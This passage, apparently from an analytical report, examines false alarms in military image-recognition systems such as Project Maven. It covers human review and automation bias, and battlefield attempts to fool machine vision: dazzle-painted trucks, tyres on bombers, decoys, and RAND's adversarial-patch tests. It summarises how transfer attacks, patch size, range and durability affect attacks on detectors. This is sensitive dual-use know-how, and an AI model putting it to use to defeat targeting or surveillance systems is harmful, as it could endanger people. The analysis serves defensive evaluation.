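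If the force moves to new terrain, where the detector still finds 90% of the launchers but errs on 1% of the empty tiles, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms, and under 1% of its alarms are right. An analyst would have to check about 112 alarms for each launcher found, compared with 12 before. An error rate of 1% is not pessimistic for unfamiliar surroundings, since some of the open-vocabulary detectors that Kim and colleagues tested under forest trees did far worse.

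Real searches can involve similar proportions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite pictures for the US government. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency, estimates that an object of interest fills about 0.02% of the picture, or one part in 5,000. If a detector erred on 0.1% of areas of that size, it would raise about five false alarms in every picture, including the many that contain no target.

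### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

The table shows how many more launchers an operator misses by raising the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms. It uses a simple model in which the scores of empty tiles and launchers follow two normal distributions of equal width. The second row describes the detector from the example.

| Threshold | Launchers found (of 100) | False alarms | Alarms that are right (%) |
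|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 10,000 | 1 |
| As in the example | 90 | 1,000 | 8 |
| High | 74 | 100 | 43 |
| Very high | 54 | 10 | 84 |

Cutting the false alarms from 1,000 to 10 means losing 36 of the 90 launchers.

In the same model, false alarms rise tenfold on new terrain if the scores of the empty tiles go up by only about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The operator can get back to 1,000 false alarms by raising the threshold by the same amount, but the detector will then find only 70 launchers. Even that figure assumes that the launchers' own scores stay the same, and the laboratory tests described earlier suggest that bad weather and noise often lower them.

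The best setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst only has to look at a picture, checking a dozen alarms for each launcher found may be better than searching a million tiles by eye. The same precision would be indefensible if each alarm led directly to a strike.

### Early figures from Project Maven and the US Air Force

The best-known military recognition programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines pictures with many other kinds of intelligence.

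*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven. Maven's first detectors went to Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, the operators later found some use for the software. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

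This is close to a measurement of false positives, since it puts precision below 50%. However, it does not distinguish detections of nonexistent objects from real objects given the wrong label, and it gives no rate per hour of video. It also describes software from the project's first years, so it is not an estimate for 2026.

A US Air Force test from 2021 is a clearer example of distribution shift. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson describes an experimental model that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right about 25% of the time, but according to Simpson, its confidence indicated 90% accuracy.

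Simpson gave only an accuracy figure, so the share of errors that were false alarms is unknown. The mismatch between accuracy and the model's confidence still matters, because raising the confidence threshold helps only if false detections tend to score lower than correct ones. If a model gives false detections a confidence of 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 will not remove them.

Simpson blamed the training data. The usual remedy is to collect more pictures, but this is harder for armed forces than for car makers. An army may have plenty of overhead pictures of a foreign missile and almost none from the side, while anybody can photograph pedestrians from every angle. So developers increasingly generate artificial training pictures from real ones.

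### Maven against human analysts

The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and that *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

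These are again accuracy figures, and they could mean at least two things:

- If 60% is the share of real objects that Maven identified correctly, it missed or misnamed 40% of objects overall and more than 70% in bad conditions. The figures would then contain no information about false alarms in empty places.
- If 60% is the share of Maven's detections that were right, there were about 0.7 wrong detections for every right one overall, and more than 2.3 in bad conditions.

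The figures cannot be the share of all tiles that the system handled correctly, because in the launcher example a detector that never reported anything would score 99.99% on that measure.

The first reading seems more natural for a comparison with analysts, who may have named objects in the same pictures. If so, the comparison shows that people identified objects more accurately, but not that they raised fewer false alarms. It also leaves out how long the analysts and the system took. Maven runs many models on different kinds of data, and they have probably changed since 2024, so the 60% is not a good estimate of any one model's current performance.

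Livingstone uses the Pentagon data to support a remark by Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate of misses and may have little to do with Maven's errors. It also can't be used to work out a false alarm rate, because a system that misses most camouflaged vehicles could raise few false alarms or many.

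### What officials published in 2025 and 2026

Maven is more widely used now than when those figures appeared. All US combatant commands use it, and its uses now include logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

The Pentagon's inspector general set out to assess how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its work and fielded it, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology. The report, Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026), is classified, as is its one recommendation, which remains open. There is no redacted version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the inspectors measured false alarms. In June 2026, the inspector general announced a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations and sent the notice to the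 NGA, among others.

The contents of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), list no article on Maven. The office judged only 4 of the 11 systems it could assess to be operationally effective, but those systems include weapons and equipment of many kinds, so the result is not evidence about image recognition. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the defence secretary cut the office's staff by more than half and that its oversight list lost 99 programmes.

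The NGA's statements are more specific about speed than about errors. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the agency had cut latency, the delay before its models produce detections, by 80% in a year, and called speed the best way to judge the year's progress. Faster processing helps when targets move, but it does not affect whether a detection is right. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as able to tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy", but gives no figure.

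MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has accredited two models, one of them within Maven, using set evaluation criteria and a standard document describing each model, called a "model card". A useful card would give the number of false alarms per square kilometre at the threshold in use, separately for each type of terrain and sensor, along with the share of targets missed. From an overall accuracy figure alone, a commander could not work out how many false alarms to expect in a new area.

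### What can a human reviewer catch?

A person who checks each alarm acts as a second test. Suppose the reviewer accepts 95% of the real launchers, and rejects 90% of the false alarms when careful but only half when hurried. The table shows how many of the alarms from the example remain after review.

| Terrain and reviewer | Real launchers accepted | False alarms accepted | Accepted alarms that are right (%) |
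|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, careful | 86 | 100 | 46 |
| Familiar, hurried | 86 | 500 | 15 |
| New, careful | 86 | 1,000 | 8 |
| New, hurried | 86 | 5,000 | 2 |

Even careful review leaves more false alarms than real launchers. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing the alarms takes about nine hours for the familiar terrain and about 84 hours for the new terrain. A reviewer with a fixed deadline will therefore tend to rush on the new terrain, where the detector performs worst.

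The calculation assumes that every false alarm is equally easy for the reviewer to judge. But people should easily reject many of the errors described in earlier sections, such as a "vehicle" that is plainly a patterned sheet lying on a road. They will do much worse with a convincing decoy. Small targets are also difficult, because a launcher that covers only a few pixels may look like a shed to any reviewer.

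A second source of information can help more than a second look at the same picture. Whitworth wants several sources to agree before the agency calls an identification certain. If a second sensor confirmed 90% of the real launchers and 5% of the false alarms, as in the earlier example of combined sensors, 62% of the confirmed alarms on the familiar terrain would be real launchers.

Reviewing alarms cannot recover the ten launchers that the detector missed, because nobody looks at the tiles without an alarm. It also fails when reviewers check a target against wrong information. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarises press accounts that blame the February 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The strike is not evidence of an adversarial input.

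### Trusting an alarm too much or too little

People may also accept an alarm because a machine raised it, a tendency known as automation bias. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how, in the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew fired on the system's recommendation and killed both airmen on the jet. The system used radar, not an image detector, and the error was a false positive in the wider sense, because the system mislabelled a real aircraft.

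Human review did not stop the error. The British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the rules for firing and the way the Patriot classified targets, so the case does not show how much of the failure came from excessive trust in the machine.

More recent accounts suggest that review can become routine. One officer told Manson of agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections may have been obviously right, but an officer working at that pace has little time to notice one that is wrong.

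More targets also mean less time to check each one. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. A team that could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have two minutes for each of 5,000. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, also thinks the time for review is far too short and expects mistakes as a result.

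ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, goes further and argues that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice when a model fails in a new environment. Simpson's test supports part of this argument, because the model's confidence stayed high when it was wrong. The test did not examine whether an operator looking at the same pictures would have noticed the errors.

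Users can also trust a system too little. The operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first detectors. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot who, during tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, switched off an AI assistant before it could help. People have good reason to ignore a system that often raises false alarms, but they may then also ignore its correct alarms.

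These are individual cases, not controlled experiments. They show that reviewers sometimes accept false alarms and sometimes dismiss real ones, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would have to give trained analysts alarms already known to be true or false, vary the time limit and the share of false alarms, and have a comparison group judge the same pictures without the detector's label.

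Armed forces could learn some of this from their own operations, but only if someone later finds out what was at each location. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. A reviewer's approval is a poor substitute for that check. If reviewers accept 98% of alarms without looking closely, a force that counts approvals as correct detections will record 98% precision, whatever was on the ground.

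## What is known about fooling machine vision in war?

Russia and Ukraine both use weapons that find targets partly by how the targets look, and both have tried to mislead the other side's weapons. Photographs show many of these attempts, but it is much harder to find out whether they worked, because the people who know are fighting the war and have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

| Measure | In photographs | What people claim | Measured effect on an image detector |
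|---|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks (2026) | Yes, two patterns | A Ukrainian commander says they do not stop strikes | None reported |
| Tyres on aircraft (from 2023) | Yes, including from satellites | A US official said they cause difficulty for many vision models | None reported |
| Aircraft and submarine outlines painted on the ground | Yes | Observers think they are meant to attract missiles | None reported |
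| Decoy drones with a strong radar echo (from 2024) | Yes | Media reports put them at half of the drones in Russian attacks | None reported (they target radar) |

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began appearing on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels, and resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy introduced in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed.

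At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The drones it used included the US-made Hornet, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Software on the drone may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then completes the attack. Russian military bloggers wrote that the paint was meant to confuse this kind of guidance, and outside experts think that is likely.

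Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures the model learned from. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, similarly said that a detector trained on Russian vehicles may have learned to rely on dark green paint or the "Z" symbol, so a pattern missing from its training data should affect its performance.

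This is deliberate distribution shift. The aim is to make the detector miss a real truck, which would be a false negative. None of the published accounts mentions a pattern computed against a detector, and two very different designs appeared within days, which looks more like improvisation.

A pattern does not have to be computed to have an effect, as Woo and Lee's digital tests of random roof patches showed. But some garish patterns that Lian and colleagues tested in a simulator made people easier to detect, so the stripes could also help the drone.

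The camera also captures less detail of the pattern at greater distances. With the earlier example camera, a stripe 30 centimetres wide covers four pixels at 150 metres and one pixel at 600 metres. Farther away, the stripes blur into grey, and the detector receives an image of a fairly ordinary truck in an unusual colour.

### Thermal cameras and human operators

A thermal camera may not record the stripes. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report, the researcher Branka Marijan points out that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry thermal as well as ordinary cameras, and that paint does not change the heat from an engine. But Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, thinks the result depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's thermal signature.

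Another obstacle is that people notice a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. In July, Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group, still described battlefield drones as flown by remote operators.

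How well a truck is protected by paint that fools a detector depends heavily on whether the operator watches the whole video or only the objects the software flags. Suppose a detector finds 90% of plain trucks but only 50% of striped ones, while a person watching the same video notices 40% of plain trucks and 80% of striped ones. If they make errors independently, together they find 94% of plain trucks and 90% of striped ones, so the paint lowers the share found by only four percentage points. But an operator who supervises several drones may look only at flagged objects, and then the paint lowers the share found from 90% to at most 50%.

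Sources on both sides doubt that the paint works. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the paint will not stop his side from burning the trucks. He has an obvious interest in saying so and gives no figures. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks also thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms. His view is a little more persuasive because it goes against his own side's interest.

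### How retraining could cause false alarms

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine could retrain its models on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern, restarting the cycle. Newdick adds that a drone could even be trained to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

That remedy risks false positives. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may start to flag similar shapes, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. RFE/RL reports that some of the roads under attack also carry civilian traffic. De Cubber similarly says that a military model has to be narrow, so that a detector trained on army buses does not generalise to school buses.

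Nobody has published evidence that this has happened in Ukraine, but the mechanism is plausible. ARMOR, the aerial defence described earlier, had a similar problem partway through its training. A team under pressure to recognise a new paint scheme would need to test the updated model on civilian traffic as well as striped trucks.

### Tyres on bombers and aircraft painted on concrete

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. A satellite picture from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage, and later pictures show other types of aircraft covered the same way. The War Zone, a defence news site, argued at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that use image matching, which compares the view from the missile's camera with stored pictures of the target. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial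 Attack*, the site said the tactic's effectiveness was unknown.

A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion about AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this as official confirmation of the tyres' purpose.

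The quoted words support only the narrower claim that tyres cause problems for many vision models. Moore gave no test results and no example of a missile that missed. An image-matching seeker may also work quite differently from a neural object detector, so proving an effect on one would not prove it on the other.

Moore's main concern was how quickly a military can respond. Users near the front should be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained, because if that takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

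At Engels-2, someone also painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac, close to a real one covered in tyres. A similar outline of a submarine, with a fake tower, appeared at a Russian naval base. According to The War Zone, the outlines were most likely meant to draw missiles away from real targets. If so, they are attempts to create a false positive, on the same principle as the projected pedestrians that made a Tesla brake. The War Zone does not report that a missile hit any of the outlines.

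### Decoys as the military false positive

A decoy imitates the features an enemy uses to recognise a target, such as its shape, heat or radar echo. It does not depend on a flaw in the model. If a wooden launcher has the right outline from above, a detector that labels it a launcher is working as its developers trained it to.

The best-documented examples from the war in Ukraine target radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed Russian drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, so that the drone's echo resembles that of an armed Shahed. According to media reports that Maurin cites, such decoys make up half of the drones launched at Ukraine and cost less than $10,000 each.

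The cost to the defender depends on the interceptor. Suppose an attack includes 50 decoys, which cost Russia at most $500,000 in total, and the defender fires one interceptor at each. At $500,000 per missile, towards the lower end of Maurin's range for Western interceptors, the defender spends $25 million on decoys. With Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone, which costs $2,500, the defender spends $125,000, which may be less than the decoys cost.

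Maurin proposes that armies should also aim deception at the software that sorts and classifies what sensors detect, but calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The one episode Maurin observed directly involved deceiving people, when Russian soldiers near Pokrovsk came out of a bunker after Ukrainians made a fake radio call in January 2025. Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

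Decoys can also fail. Maurin expects a classifier trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake, although the decoy would still have taken some of an analyst's time. In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone and that a decoy must also imitate a real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

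A good decoy is harder to deal with than an ordinary false alarm because it can pass human review. In the earlier launcher example, careful review left 86 real launchers and 100 false alarms. If the enemy adds 100 decoys that neither the detector nor the reviewer can tell from real launchers, another 86 false targets pass review, and the share of accepted alarms that are real launchers falls from 46% to 32%. Before review, the decoys raise the number of alarms only from 1,090 to 1,180.

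Neither Maurin nor the reporters who covered the trucks and tyres describe a combat case in which a computed pattern made a detector register a target that was not there. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case because it would look like any other false alarm, and a military that worked out the cause would have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of a public example is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

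### RAND's 2022 assessment

The most detailed public assessment of such attacks in military use comes from RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the government. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They consider such attacks difficult to design and deploy, and often inferior to cheaper methods that do not involve AI.

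Zhang and colleagues imagine a force that looks for a valuable enemy asset with optical cameras, radar images and intercepted signals. Software searches the data, and people review its detections. The enemy can either hide the asset or use decoys to overwhelm the reviewers with false positives. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They left false positives for future work, so their reassuring conclusion does not apply to attacks that use decoys.

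In the main field test, a drone filmed a Jeep driving through scrub and desert with printed patches attached to it, from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). The patches were computed with full knowledge of three Faster R-CNN models, each trained on different overhead pictures. In digital tests, the patches reduced the models' detection scores to nearly zero. In the real footage, they had some effect at low altitude but none above about 100 feet (30 metres).

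This appears to be the Jeep trial mentioned earlier. The technical paper on that trial reports that the attack did not work as intended in any frame. The two accounts are compatible because the RAND report counts any disturbance of the Jeep's box as an effect. In the report's example pictures from 100 feet, the models drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. An operator would still have seen that something was there, and at least one of the boxes would be a false positive under the usual definition.

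None of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The effect of the patches is therefore difficult to separate from that of distribution shift.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated corner reflectors in radar images. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, but retraining on such images restored it to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random over the scene left mAP at 57%. They may still have caused false alarms, because mAP does not always fall when false alarms increase.

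They recommend combining several sensors, since a printed patch should not fool a radar. But they warn against a simple majority vote, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, even with no attacker involved. The software also changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of the pedestrian's previous movement.

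### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

In February 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on defences. DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with an altered stop sign that a car mistakes for a 45 mph speed limit sign and drives past. This example closely resembles the 2017 sticker attack, which fooled a classifier but not the ordinary detectors that Lu and colleagues tested.

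GARD's best-known public results are testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed where researchers can run defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the software library that Armory uses. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported in March that DARPA had passed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. The handover shows that the Pentagon wanted the tools, but not how often an attack would succeed against a weapon in use.

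DARPA's next programme on the subject, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses that gap more directly. It is unrelated to the textured-object attack of the same name. DARPA acknowledged in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had demonstrated attacks mostly in laboratories, where they control the data. SABER is meant to build a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

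The planned tests are much closer to military conditions than most published experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists as test platforms a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team has to consider effects on several sensors and will receive more information about the system in some tests than in others. These plans come from a call for proposals in spring 2025, so they include no success rates.

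Would-be contractors also asked whether a team that specialised in hacking could compete, and DARPA replied that it definitely could. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise says that hacking an AI system is often more practical than attacking it mathematically, provided the attacker can get in. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. An intruder who reaches the image stream could use the digital methods that work so well in the laboratory, and would not need a pattern that survives printing, distance and weather.

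### What would an attack in the field need?

An attacker without that access has to place something in the scene. Whether this works depends on what the attacker knows about the model, where the camera is, how long the effect has to last and how much upkeep the object needs.

Zhang and colleagues list the attacker's need for extensive knowledge of the model among the main obstacles, but their own experiment gives this limited support. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and attacked it repeatedly with the fast gradient sign method, varying the information the attacker had.

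| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73 |
| Everything, including the weights | 8 |
| Architecture and training data | 10 |
| Architecture only | 15 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Neither | 18 |

Even the least informed attacker greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. Blurring that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised accuracy only to 20%. Splitting the training data among three models, so that the defender could keep spares in reserve, made each model weaker, and accuracy under the same attack fell to between 10% and 12%.

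These figures probably overstate how easy it is to attack without inside knowledge, because the attacker could change every pixel and all the pictures came from one uniform collection. Detectors can be much harder to attack this way. The patch that imitates a person, computed on YOLOv2, barely worked on SSD. In a war, an attacker might learn more from captured equipment, though a software update could make that knowledge out of date.

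**Range.** Zhang and colleagues contrast their drone, at most 400 feet up, with a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet whose target is 250 kilometres away. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. Scaling the patch in proportion to distance gives an even larger size. If a patch 4 feet wide stops working at 100 feet, the same camera at 25,000 feet would need one 1,000 feet (300 metres) wide, even if it pointed straight down.

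But a surveillance aircraft would use a much longer lens. A lens that makes the vehicle large enough to recognise also enlarges a patch on it by the same factor. The football-field estimate may therefore be too pessimistic about attacks on high-quality cameras. However, no published test discussed here shows a printed pattern working at military surveillance distances. Cheng and colleagues' sheet for hiding people, one of the better-controlled examples, still had an effect at 45 metres.

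The attacker does not choose the angle from which a camera sees the vehicle. A poster on the roof is useless against a camera that sees only the side, and even a visible pattern can fail at an angle its designer did not simulate. Painting the whole vehicle would keep the pattern in view. Zhang and colleagues thought it infeasible to work such patterns into a moving vehicle's camouflage paint, but the striped trucks show that an army will cover working vehicles in very conspicuous designs. They do not show whether a computed design would work on those vehicles.

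A hiding attack has to keep working for as long as the vehicle is in view. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch succeeds in 99% of frames, a detector that processes 30 frames a second will still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes the failures are independent. If the same number of failures came in bursts of ten frames, the average gap between bursts would be 33 seconds, and tracking would be much harder.

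The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants to create false targets. A pattern that succeeds in only 1% of frames would produce one about every 3.3 seconds. Software that waits for several detections in a row would reject most of these if they were isolated, but the attack can fail most of the time and still waste a reviewer's attention. RAND's strongest argument against attacks that hide objects therefore does not apply here.

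Wear and changing conditions can make printed patterns less effective. Wang, He and colleagues tested road posters that lost some of their effect when wrinkled and more in shade. They did not test mud, dust or months of weather, all of which a pattern on a military vehicle would have to withstand.

The defender's response may matter more than wear. Zhang and colleagues expect an attack to work only once if the defender notices it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. They estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks and installing a software update would take hours. Moore's example of a six-month delay suggests that military organisations can be far slower. For the attacker, repainting a truck takes little effort, but replacing a pattern the size of a football field every few days would be impractical.

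Hiding attacks are harder to counter by retraining, since a defender may not realise that the detector missed something. A false target leaves an image that someone can examine and add to the training data, although retraining should help less against a convincing decoy than against a strange pattern on a sheet.
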